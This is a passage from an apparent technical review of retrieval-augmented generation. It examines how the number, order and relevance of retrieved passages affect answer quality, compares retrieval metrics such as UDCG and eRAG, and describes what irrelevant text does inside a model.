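The answers improved along with the hit rate when the number of passages (*k*) rose from two to three. Beyond three, the hit rate kept rising but exact match fell by 11 points. If every exact match came from a prompt that contained the answer, the model answered 65% of those prompts correctly at *k* = 2, 64% at *k* = 3, 52% at *k* = 4 and 46% at *k* = 5.

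Muthyam suggests that the extra text diluted the model's attention or competed with the right passage, but also mentions truncation, which may explain much of the fall. The software packed up to about 452 tokens of passages into a prompt and cut the whole input at 512 tokens. The question came after the passages, so a cut at the end would have removed the instructions first and then the question. Prompts averaged 470 tokens at *k* = 5, so many must have been close to the limit.

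Individual runs also seem to reflect how passages were packed into the prompt more than distraction. With 120-token passages, exact match fell from 49.6% at *k* = 3 to 19.6% at *k* = 5, even though more prompts contained the answer. With 140-token passages, exact match rose from 26.0% at *k* = 4 to 45.4% at *k* = 5. About the same share of prompts contained the answer at both depths, so neither better coverage nor an extra distractor can explain the rise.

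The sweep shows that hit rate and answer quality can move in opposite directions, but it is weak evidence that distractors were the cause. Muthyam doesn't separate wrong answers from "NOT_FOUND" replies, so it isn't clear whether the model hallucinated more at *k* = 5 or declined to answer more often.

### Other sweeps

Three recent papers on other ways of supplying knowledge to a model also tested ordinary RAG, their baseline, with different numbers of passages. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used specialist questions about catalytic materials and vaccine adjuvants (substances that strengthen the immune response). *Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared three passages with five for seven models on tests in biology, law and finance. *You Don't Need Pre-built Graphs for RAG* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used questions that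 need several passages, and also varied the number of passages for its own system, LogicRAG.

| Study | Answering model | Values of *k* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muthyam | FLAN-T5-base | 2 to 5 | Best at 3, then a steep fall |
| Li and colleagues, materials | Qwen3-8B | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Best at 3, then nearly flat |
| Li and colleagues, adjuvants | Qwen3-8B | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Best at 5, then nearly flat |
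| Wei and colleagues | Seven models, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | 3, 5 | 5 better in 11 comparisons, 3 better in 10 |
| Chen, Zhou and colleagues, ordinary RAG | GPT-4o-mini | 1, 3, 5 | Rising, with smaller gains after 3 |
| Chen, Zhou and colleagues, LogicRAG | GPT-4o-mini | 1 to 20 | Rising, then nearly flat |

Li and colleagues attribute the decline after the peak to distractors, but the decline was under one point on BERTScore, which measures how similar a reply is to the reference text. On materials, the score was 57.5 without retrieval, 60.2 with one passage and 61.1 with three, and it stayed between 60.3 and 60.7 with more. On adjuvants, it was 53.6 without retrieval, 60.0 with one passage and 60.8 with five, and it never fell below 60.4 with more. Most of the benefit came from the first passage. BERTScore may also miss a single wrong fact in a long answer, so these figures are weak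 evidence about hallucination.

In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, 17 of the 21 differences were smaller than one point. The two largest, both in finance, favoured three passages over five. OLMo-2-7B scored 48.4 without retrieval, 45.9 with three passages and 40.9 with five. Qwen3-0.6B scored 23.3, 24.9 and 21.4 in the same conditions. Distractors could have caused these drops, but the tests require short answers in a fixed format, and a longer prompt may make a small model less likely to follow that format.

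Extra passages helped more on the questions used by Chen, Zhou and colleagues. The table gives the share of 1,000 questions from each dataset that ordinary RAG answered correctly, as judged by a language model.

| Dataset | No retrieval | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.3% | 48.6% | 53.1% | 53.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 24.3% | 37.3% | 42.0% | 45.6% |
| MuSiQue | 14.0% | 18.5% | 23.6% | 23.6% |

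LogicRAG splits a question into parts, searches for each part in turn and condenses what it finds into a running summary. Its accuracy generally improved up to *k* = 20, though on 2WikiMultiHopQA the gains from 10 to 20 were marginal and on HotpotQA accuracy levelled off near 10. The summary removes much of the irrelevant text before the model writes its final answer, so these results don't show that GPT-4o-mini can ignore the noise in 20 passages. Retrieving more passages also used more tokens, with more than 6,000 per MuSiQue question at *k* = 20.

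### Why the best depth differs

Part of the difference comes from how many passages a question needs. A SQuAD question comes from one paragraph, so once the search has found that paragraph, any further passage is likely to be noise. A question from 2WikiMultiHopQA may need facts from two or more articles, so a larger *k* can improve the evidence even when the hit rate no longer rises.

The effect of adding passages also depends on the answering model. FLAN-T5-base could read only 512 tokens, while GPT-4o-mini could read every passage it was given. Wei and colleagues tested several Qwen3 models, and in all three subjects the smallest did better with three passages and the eight-billion-parameter model did better with five. Larger models may cope better with extra text, but most of the differences were too small to be sure.

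Passage length also matters, because the same *k* retrieves different amounts of text in different systems. *LongRAG* (2024) compares many short passages with a few long ones, within a budget of 40,000 tokens. With short passages, recall reached 91% at *k* = 200, but the answers got worse, which the paper attributes to the large number of distractors. With long passages, recall and answer quality both rose or levelled off as *k* went from one to eight. One likely reason is that a long passage surrounds the answer with text from the same source, while 200 short ones can come from many sources that merely resemble the question.

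Splitting documents into very short passages can also remove the answer before the search begins. Muthyam's software discarded fragments of 20 tokens or fewer, which removed the answers to 23 of the 500 questions with 80-token passages, compared with 3 at 140 tokens. The best *k* for one system therefore has to be tested again after a change of model, passage length or kind of question. Some newer systems choose *k* separately for each question.

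### Separating distraction from length

A larger *k* changes several things at once, so a sweep cannot by itself show that distractors caused a decline. The prompt gets longer, the relevant passage may end up farther from the question, and the added passages differ in content from the earlier ones. To isolate the effect of content, researchers have to keep the number of passages fixed and replace some of them.

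In four settings, with *k* at either 2 or 5, Muthyam replaced each retrieved passage with a random one at a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%.

| Chance of replacement | Hit rate | Answer present in the prompt | Exact match | Exact matches per prompt with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.1% | 67.2% | 42.1% | 63% |
| 20% | 63.9% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 62% |
| 30% | 56.1% | 54.1% | 33.9% | 63% |

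The last column, calculated from the two before it, hardly changes, so nearly all of the loss came from prompts that no longer contained the answer. Random passages seem to have done little harm when the answer was still in the prompt, which agrees with the small losses that Mazuryk and colleagues measured for such passages.

*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with hard distractors, using short factual questions from PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Every prompt had five passages, one of them relevant. In the baseline, the other four were weak distractors by the thresholds of Amiraz and colleagues. The researchers replaced one of these four with a hard distractor, in either the third place or the fifth, which is closest to the question. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B.

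| Hard distractor | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| In 3rd place | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| In 5th place | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.1 points with the hard distractor in third place and 7.4 points with it in fifth. The prompts in all three rows had the same number of passages, one of them relevant, so neither a longer prompt nor a missing answer can explain the loss. This supports the idea that distractors contribute to the declines in some sweeps, but doesn't show how much of any one decline they cause.

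### Stronger retrievers leave harder distractors

A better search might seem to solve the problem by bringing in fewer irrelevant passages. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, found that it can make the decline steeper. They ran Natural Questions through four models with long context windows, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, and two retrievers. The embedding model e5 had a relevant passage in its top 40 for 90% of questions, and the keyword search BM25 for 73%. (Jin and colleagues call these figures recall, but they measure whether a relevant passage is present, which is the hit rate.)

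With e5, accuracy rose at first for every model and then fell sharply or levelled off as more passages were added. With BM25, accuracy generally kept rising or slipped only slightly. e5 therefore had the worse decline despite its higher precision, and Jin and colleagues conclude that precision alone is an inadequate measure of retrieval quality.

Part of the pattern may be saturation, since a strong retriever usually ranks the relevant passage near the top and later passages add little except length. A weak retriever may still be finding answers it missed earlier at rank 30, and these gains can outweigh the harm from added irrelevant passages. To isolate the effect of the irrelevant passages, Jin and colleagues gave three models one gold passage and varying numbers of irrelevant ones from e5, Contriever, BM25 or a random draw. Since the gold passage was always present, any difference between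 retrievers could come only from the irrelevant passages.

Accuracy generally fell as the number of distractors grew, and distractors from stronger retrievers did more harm than those from weaker retrievers or those drawn at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro remained accurate with random distractors but not with retrieved ones. Leto and colleagues grouped passages by similarity to the question and found no such trend, so the result may depend on the questions and on whether some apparent distractors contain an answer.

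### Rank and distracting effect

Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages were, on average, more distracting the higher they ranked in the search results, whichever retrieval method was used. They measured the distracting effect of each irrelevant passage returned and averaged the results by rank over four datasets.

A highly ranked passage that lacks the answer is probably still similar to the question, and that similarity can mislead the language model as it misled the retriever. A passage at rank 20 is usually less similar to the question and easier for the model to ignore.

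Li and colleagues describe one such near miss, in which a user asked how the adjuvant AbISCO-300 acts on certain immune cells. The search and reranker returned passages about a different adjuvant, AbISCO-100, that mostly covered antibody responses. The answering model, Qwen3-8B, in effect declined to answer, which was the right response to that evidence. A more easily misled model might have described AbISCO-100 instead.

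Cuconasu and colleagues found that more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages from an embedding search. The average distracting effect was low at the very top of the ranking, where most passages were relevant and counted as zero. It rose as irrelevant passages appeared, then fell close to zero near the bottom. Changing *k* between 5 and 10 therefore mostly adds or removes weak distractors, because the worst ones rank higher. Precision falls steadily as *k* rises over that range, even though each added passage does less harm.

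In tests by Amiraz and colleagues, reranking made the irrelevant passages left in the top five even more distracting, but this probably depends on the reranker adding information that the original search lacked. In Muthyam's system, the reranker scored passages by a similar measure to the original search and had almost no effect. In the best setting, the scores with and without it were identical.

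### Why a better search still gives better answers

Cuconasu and colleagues compared four search pipelines: BM25 and the embedding model BGE, each with and without a reranker. The pipelines with higher hit rates and precision also returned more distracting passages, but still led to better answers. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B when given each pipeline's top five passages in random order.

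| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 51.0% |
| BM25 with reranker | 59.8% |
| BGE | 68.4% |
| BGE with reranker | 71.0% |

The best pipeline scored 20 points higher than the worst, while one hard distractor lowered the score by 6 to 7 points in the controlled test. Even if switching from the worst pipeline to the best had added a hard distractor to every prompt, the loss would have been about a third of the gain.

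An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a weak search returns one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones with an average distracting effect of 0.2. A strong search returns three relevant passages and two irrelevant ones with an average effect of 0.5. The strong search's irrelevant passages are much more distracting on average, but the model has three passages with the answer instead of one, and fewer irrelevant ones to reject. The strong search will also find the answer to some questions that the weak search missed.

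The gains from better search also shrink as the hit rate approaches its limit. Adding a reranker to BM25 raised accuracy by 8.8 points, but adding the same reranker to BGE raised it by only 2.6.

### The order of passages

A relevant passage's position in the prompt can also reduce its influence. Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the beginning and end of a prompt better than information in between, and they called this problem "lost in the middle". Early tests usually moved one relevant passage around among irrelevant ones, and the effect of position could be large, as it was for Llama-2-7B in *The Power of Noise*.

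In the 2025 test with weak distractors, the relevant passage's position had a much smaller effect. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy ranged from 79.0% with the passage in second place to 82.7% with it in fifth. A hard distractor among weak ones also had a larger average effect at the beginning or end of the prompt (36% to 44%) than in the middle (28% to 34%). Positions that help the model use a relevant passage therefore also make a distractor more harmful.

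Relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top. Cuconasu and colleagues tested five ways of ordering the top five passages from BGE with the reranker. They used the controlled tests to work out which positions most influenced each model and where distractors had the least effect.

| Model | By rank, best first | By rank, best last | Random order | Best-ranked in the favoured places | Best-ranked where distractors have least effect |
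|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.8% |

None of the passage orders scored significantly differently from a random order. The largest gap was for Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 2.5 points lower than with a random order when the best-ranked passage came first, farthest from the question. According to the researchers, an order that moves relevant passages to the favoured positions also moves hard distractors there, so the benefit and harm roughly cancel out.

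Jin and colleagues did find a benefit from reordering. Their method puts the highest-ranked passages at both ends of the list and the lowest-ranked in the middle, so six passages appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2. It made almost no difference with few passages but improved accuracy clearly and consistently with many. The two studies are compatible, since Cuconasu and colleagues used only 5 or 10 passages. In a much longer prompt, the middle holds far more text, most of it from low in the ranking, where relevant passages are rare.

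The position of the answer within a passage also matters, because it affects whether the search finds that passage. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) reports a test with about 12,000 SQuAD questions and four versions of one small retriever. Three were trained on data skewed towards answers in one part of the passage, and the fourth on balanced data. The answering model (Qwen3-8B), the prompt and the order of the passages stayed the same, so only the search could change the answers.

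Accuracy followed each retriever's training bias. An index measured how strongly accuracy depended on the answer's position. With one passage, the index was 0.448 for the worst skewed retriever and 0.104 for the one with balanced training. With five passages, it fell to 0.335 and 0.055. Fetching more passages therefore made up for some of the skewed retriever's misses, but balanced training reduced the dependence far more, even with a single passage.

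## Which retrieval scores predict the quality of answers

The hit rate in Muthyam's sweep kept rising after the answers started getting worse. Generating and grading answers after every change to a search is slow and costly, so developers would like a retrieval score that rises and falls with answer quality. To find one, researchers compute several retrieval scores for the same questions, grade the answers, and correlate each score with the grades.

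### Ten prompts for each question

Trappolini and colleagues took the 25 highest-ranked passages for each question and drew five at random to make a context, the set of passages that goes into one prompt. They built ten contexts per question and balanced the sample so that half of the contexts held at least one relevant passage. Six models answered the questions from these contexts, with an instruction to abstain if the passages lacked the answer.

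The researchers then ranked the ten contexts by outcome, with correct answers first, abstentions next and wrong answers last. Spearman's correlation measures how well this ranking agrees with the ranking by a retrieval score. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Each comparison stays within one question, so an easy question can't inflate the result.

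The table averages the correlations over five question-answering datasets. UDCG is the researchers' own score.

| Model | Hit rate | nDCG | Precision | UDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.570 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.547 | 0.534 | 0.566 | 0.628 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.665 | 0.640 | 0.663 | 0.728 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.601 | 0.580 | 0.609 | 0.655 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.623 | 0.601 | 0.640 | 0.667 |
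| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.423 | 0.428 | 0.477 | 0.593 |
| All six | 0.555 | 0.543 | 0.578 | 0.640 |

Precision had a higher correlation with answer quality than hit rate did in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, though its average lead was only 0.02. Three of the seven exceptions involved Llama-3.3-70B, two involved Mistral-7B, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B had one each. A strong model may need only one good passage, which could explain the exceptions for Llama-3.3-70B. But six of the seven exceptions were on two datasets, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NoMIRACL, so the kind of question may matter as much as the model.

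Hit rate gives the same score to every context with a relevant passage, so it can differ from precision only in how it ranks those contexts. Every context had five passages, so each additional relevant passage meant one fewer irrelevant passage, and the comparison can't show whether adding the relevant passage or removing the irrelevant one helped. For any one question, recall would rank the contexts exactly as precision does, because both divide the number of relevant passages in the context by a constant. The result therefore supports recall as much as precision.

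### A score that subtracts for distractors

UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain) builds on the distracting effect of Amiraz and colleagues. It applies the same probability of answering to relevant passages as well, and counts it as positive for them and negative for irrelevant ones. This is the passage's utility:

*u*(*q*, *p*) = *R*(*q*, *p*) × (1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*))

Here *R*(*q*, *p*) is 1 if the passage is relevant and −1 if it is not. The score for a context of *k* passages is:

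UDCG = σ( (1/*k*) × Σ *u*<sup>+</sup> + (γ/*k*) × Σ *u*<sup>−</sup> )

The first sum runs over the positive utilities and the second over the negative ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The weight γ was 1/3 in the experiments, so three passages that always mislead the model cancel out one relevant passage that it always uses.

The parental-leave list from earlier can serve as an example, with invented probabilities.

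| Passage | Relevant | Probability of answering | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on sick leave | no | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Staff handbook on parental leave | yes | 0.95 | +0.95 |
| How to apply (eight weeks' notice) | no | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Common questions about leave | yes | 0.85 | +0.85 |
| Canteen opening hours | no | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The positive utilities add up to 1.80, or 0.36 per passage. The negative ones add up to −1.20, or −0.24 per passage, and a third of that is −0.08. UDCG is therefore σ(0.36 − 0.08) = σ(0.28) = 0.570. If a second harmless passage replaced the one about eight weeks' notice, the score would rise to σ(0.34) = 0.584, while hit rate, precision and nDCG would stay the same. These differences look small because the scale is narrow, running from 0.417 for five passages that always mislead the model to 0.731 for five relevant ones that it always uses.

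Precision is a special case of this score. Setting γ to 0 removes the distractors, and setting the utility of every relevant passage to 1 makes relevance binary. The expression inside the brackets then equals the number of relevant passages divided by *k*, so UDCG = σ(precision). Because σ is an increasing function, the score ranks contexts exactly as precision does and has the same Spearman correlation.

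Trappolini's team ran an ablation, removing parts of the method one at a time to measure how much each kind of information adds. They ran it only on Natural Questions, and the table averages the results over the six models.

| Score | What it takes into account | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Whether any passage is relevant | 0.51 |
| Precision | How many passages are relevant | 0.55 |
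| UDCG without distractors | How readily the model answers from each relevant passage | 0.58 |
| Full UDCG | Also how strongly each irrelevant passage misleads the model | 0.61 |

About a quarter of UDCG's gain over hit rate comes from information about distractors. Leaving it out lowered the correlation by about 4% on average. In a second version of the score, which learns separate weights for each position in the prompt, leaving it out lowered the correlation by 3.4% to 8.0%, depending on the model. The learned weights hardly helped, with the second version averaging 0.643 over all 30 combinations, against 0.640 for the simple formula.

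Trappolini and colleagues report a headline gain of 36% for UDCG over nDCG, but the averages of their own results, 0.54 for nDCG and 0.64 for UDCG, give about 18%. The gain over precision is about 11%. When they varied *k* from 1 to 10 for Qwen-2.5-7B, UDCG's correlation stayed between 0.55 and 0.70, while those of precision and nDCG varied about 1.4 and 1.6 times as much.

UDCG needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also scores each passage separately. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on retrieval for language models, notes that a passage may be redundant in one context and supply a missing step of reasoning in another. For the question about which of two drugs regulators approved first, a passage that gives only one approval date would count as irrelevant under UDCG's labelling rules. If the model tried to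 answer from it, UDCG would penalize the passage as a distractor, even though the answer depends on that date.

### How the passages get their labels

eRAG, an older method that Salemi and Zamani (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also uses the answering model to judge passages. It gives the model one passage at a time, grades each answer against the reference answer and uses the grade as that passage's label. These labels can then be used to calculate any ordinary retrieval score, such as precision.

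They compared four ways of labelling passages. The answering model, T5-small (60 million parameters), read 50 passages per question. The table gives their results for keyword search on Natural Questions as Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings.

| Source of the labels | Hit rate | Precision | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contains the reference answer | 0.325 | 0.353 | 0.357 |
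| Passage comes from a page that the dataset lists as a source | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.179 |
| Mistral-7B judges the passage relevant | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| eRAG | 0.519 | 0.529 | 0.505 |

The choice of labels mattered far more than the choice of score. The three scores differ by at most about 0.05 within any row, while the rows differ by up to 0.5. Hit rate did better than precision with the dataset's own labels, which mark every passage of a source page as relevant, even though many lack the answer. Precision's advantage over hit rate therefore depends on good labels.

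eRAG did much worse in the later study, where its correlation averaged 0.18. Trappolini and colleagues attribute this partly to its neglect of distractors and partly to ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that they used to grade its answers. For Natural Questions, the original study had required an exact match. Word overlap can give a wrong answer some credit for sharing words with the reference, and a refusal none, whereas the later study ranked refusals above wrong answers.

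Stricter labels can also change which search system ranks first. Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026), in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, had GPT-4.1 check whether passages already labelled relevant contained evidence for an answer. In three collections of scientific and medical text, the share that did was 63.4% (SciFact), 43.4% (TREC-COVID) and 18.6% (NFCorpus). The new labels changed the ranking of the 10 or 11 search systems on all five collections tested, and the top system on four.

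Removing the same number of labels at random would have changed the order of the retrievers about as much on four of the five datasets. The exception was TREC-COVID, where the rejected passages had supplied 47.5% of the score of the retriever Contriever but only 13.6% of SPLADE-v3's. Scores based on the new labels also didn't consistently predict answer quality on new topics.

### Coverage and long reports

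A short factual answer may need only one passage, but a report needs many separate facts. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Beyond Relevance*, tested whether retrieving more of the needed facts leads to more complete reports. They built 15 search systems by pairing each of five search methods with one of two rerankers or none, and fed the results to several report-writing programs.

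Human assessors had listed the facts, or nuggets, that a full answer should contain. A report earned credit for a nugget only if it cited a document containing that fact. Among the retrieval scores, α-nDCG rewards documents that add new nuggets and discounts repeated ones, and subtopic recall is the share of nuggets found in the top 20 documents. The researchers compared both with ordinary nDCG, which uses only relevance labels. The table gives each score's Pearson correlation with report coverage, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line. Each correlation pools all topics and search systems.

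| Test | Report-writing program | α-nDCG | Subtopic recall | nDCG for relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuCLIR, detailed report requests | GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| NeuCLIR | GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.35 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| NeuCLIR | Bullet List, ten queries | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| NeuCLIR | LangGraph, repeated searches | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| TREC RAG, short questions | GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
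| TREC RAG | GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| TREC RAG | Bullet List, ten queries | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Relevance scores predicted almost nothing about the completeness of detailed reports. For short questions, which a single document can often answer, they were nearly as informative as coverage scores. The difference between relevance and coverage was less clear when Samuel and colleagues averaged each search system's results over all topics, as a developer choosing between systems would. For GPT-Researcher with one query on NeuCLIR, the correlation was then 0.81 for α-nDCG and 0.85 for relevance.

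For LangGraph, which searches again whenever it finds a gap, no retrieval score had a correlation above 0.29 in this comparison. A program that keeps rewriting its queries can partly make up for a weak search, though LangGraph's reports were not better overall. Each of these averages rests on only 15 systems, so a single unusual run can shift a correlation considerably. One of the 15 runs of GPT-Researcher with three queries on TREC RAG scored 0.26, while the others scored between 0.51 and 0.62.

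Most of these results provide little evidence about hallucination because they measure coverage, which reflects what a report leaves out, not what it gets wrong. Only a test with videos as sources also measured the share of a report's statements that were correct. Across ten search systems, this share rose with search quality (correlation about 0.65), while coverage fell (−0.54 to −0.68). According to Samuel's team, the model probably already knew the events from training and used the videos mainly to check facts.

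*DOTRAG* (2026) tested questions whose answers are lists. It reports that models filtered out many irrelevant entries but also omitted some correct ones, so high recall in the search did not guarantee high recall in the answer.

### Two meanings of recall

Schwartz and colleagues tested their score *T*, described earlier, against nDCG and the *F* measure, which combines precision and recall and so needs the total number of relevant passages, *R*:

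*F* = *r*<sub>k</sub> / (α*k* + (1 − α)*R*)

GPT-4o-mini used the top *k* passages to answer questions, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 against an ideal answer written from all the relevant passages. Its scores agreed well with the three authors' scores on a sample of 96 answers.

No score was best on every dataset. *T* did better than *F* on abstracts of scientific papers and on single sentences from HotpotQA, and *F* did better on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. nDCG was usually weaker, except on the abstracts when *k* was several times larger than *R*. The comparison slightly favours *T* and *F*, because the researchers picked the value of α that gave the highest correlation for each part of the data, and nDCG has no such setting.

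*k* relative to *R* mattered more than the choice of embedding model. On MS MARCO, the best correlation between any retrieval score and answer quality was 0.51 to 0.57 when *k* was smaller than *R*, but only 0.26 to 0.30 when *k* was at least seven times as large. On the abstracts, answers were best when *k* was close to *R*. Retrieving fewer passages left out evidence, and the researchers think that retrieving more confused the model.

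Dallaire adjusts for *R* in another way and divides what the search found by the most that any *k* passages could contain. When *k* is 5, a search that returns five highly graded passages gets full marks, even if the collection holds ten. The score subtracts no points for distractors.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, report that answer quality barely changed as recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4. Their recall, unlike the one above, is the share of an exact vector search's results that a faster, approximate search also returns, whether or not those passages are relevant.

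They replaced up to six of the ten nearest passages with the next nearest and had Llama-3.1-8B answer from the resulting ten. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, a language model's average grade for the answers stayed between 8.66 and 8.73 out of 10. Other measures of similarity to a reference answer fell by no more than 6% on any of the five datasets.

The replacements were almost as close to the question as the originals, so the test shows that a fast search need not return exactly the nearest passages. It doesn't show that a model can do without relevant passages, because the number of relevant passages may hardly have changed. The grades may also miss factual errors. On HotpotQA they stayed above 9 out of 10, although the answers' similarity to the human-written references was only about 0.5, where 1 is full agreement.

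### A test on one company's documents

In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) tested retrieval scores on a system that the telecoms company Orange was developing to answer questions in French from its business documents. Employees wrote 96 questions and marked the text that answered them. The system gave GPT-3.5 the top five passages, and two people scored its answers from 1 to 5. Their scores had a correlation of 0.85, which is roughly the highest correlation with human scores that an automatic score could be expected to reach.

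Word-level recall, the share of the marked text that the search returned, had a correlation of 0.35 with the human scores. Document-level recall had a correlation of only 0.05. It counts any passage from the right document as a success, even one that lacks the answer. With so few questions, the true word-level correlation could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.5.

Claim recall, the measure by Ru and colleagues described earlier, had a correlation of almost 0.7 with the human ratings. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality alone explains such a strong correlation. A score that only measured how easy each question was would also correlate with the ratings, because easy questions tend to get good answers, but it would be useless for comparing systems because it would give them all the same score. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing several systems on each question, much as the ten-context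 design tests several sets of passages.

### What a correlation depends on

The mix of hits and misses in the sample has a large effect. Suppose a model answers correctly in a share *a* of hits and a share *b* of misses. If *h* is the hit rate and *c* the overall share of correct answers, the correlation between having a hit and answering correctly is:

*r* = (*a* − *b*) × √(*h*(1 − *h*)) / √(*c*(1 − *c*))

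With *a* = 85% and *b* = 10%, as in the invented system described earlier, the correlation is 0.75 if half of the questions are hits and 0.42 if 95% are, although the model behaves the same way in both cases. The balanced sample used by Trappolini and colleagues therefore probably gives higher correlations than a good search would show in daily use, where fewer questions are misses. Their grading also raises the correlation, because it counted an answer as correct only if the context held a relevant passage, so a miss could lead only to an abstention or a wrong answer.

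How abstentions are scored matters most for contexts without a relevant passage. Suppose a model abstains when given five harmless passages, but answers wrongly when one of them is replaced by a passage with a distracting effect of 0.9. Hit rate, precision and nDCG are zero for both contexts. UDCG is 0.500 for the first and 0.485 for the second, so it ranks them correctly. If answers were scored by plain accuracy, the abstention and the wrong answer would both get zero, and this ranking would not count in UDCG's favor.

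The result can even depend on the choice of grader. Ghosh and colleagues filtered out passages that didn't support an answer, and human annotators confirmed that the filter tended to keep the useful evidence. Two language models then graded the same answers. Qwen's grades showed an improvement from filtering, while Claude's showed essentially none.

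## What irrelevant text does inside the model

The studies described so far compare a model's input with its output. Other researchers measure what happens in between, using open models because anyone can record and change the numbers inside them while they run.

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers, called its state, and updates the states layer by layer. A model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. At each position, a head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to mix information from those tokens into the state. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately, and they seem to hold much of the model's parametric knowledge.

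The model uses the state at the last position of the prompt to calculate a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities. If one token's logit gains 1 on another's, its odds relative to that token rise by a factor of about 2.7.

### An early map of attention

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues plotted how much Llama-2-7B attended to each passage while it answered the question about the Millennium Falcon. The model attended much more to one of the distractors than to the gold passage, which they thought had probably contributed to its wrong answer, "Han Solo".

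The map is weak evidence for that because it covers one question, which the model also got wrong with the gold passage alone. In addition, attention weights show only where a head reads, and the effect on the answer depends on what the head adds to the state.

### One sentence before the question

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed values inside the model to see how its answer changed. Their running example is the fragment "The capital of Germany is", which a model should complete with "Berlin". They put different text before it and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin".

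| Added text | Type | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Helpful | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Related | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | Random | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | Irrelevant | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Irrelevant | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Contradictory | −2.6 |

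The sentence about computers is unrelated to the question, so it resembles a random passage more than a distractor. The sentence about Munich is closer to a hard distractor because it offers a competing answer.

The average effects over many facts were smaller and varied by model. A short unrelated sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.71 in Mistral-7B, but raised it by 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B. The logits of rival answers often fell too, so in Llama the right answer's lead over its strongest rival shrank by only 0.28, cutting its odds against that rival by about a quarter. An unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens shrank the lead by 1.20 and cut the odds by 70%.

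### How the answer loses support

Kukreja and colleagues first checked whether the unrelated sentence disrupts what the model retrieves about Germany. The associations that feed-forward layers add to the state at "Germany" stayed practically the same when the sentence was present. The same layers also add associations at "Computers", so both sets of information are available to later layers.

Attention heads that the researchers call parroting heads then carry words from the added sentence to the last position. To test this, the team swapped one source word for another while holding the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the new word. Many of these heads also complete repeated patterns, so if "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, they promote "B". Without the repeated "A", 7% to 26% of their effect on "B" remained, so some of the copying doesn't depend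 on repetition.

Other heads, in the middle layers, look for an answer of the right type. They gave about 1% of their attention to unrelated text, compared with 19% to 27% for an answer stated in a matching sentence. But this low attention did not prevent the drop in the logit. When the researchers replaced the output of all the middle-layer heads at the last position with the output from a run without the unrelated text, four of the five models recovered 41% to 90% of the lost logit. The replacement also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a helpful sentence, so it would make a poor remedy.

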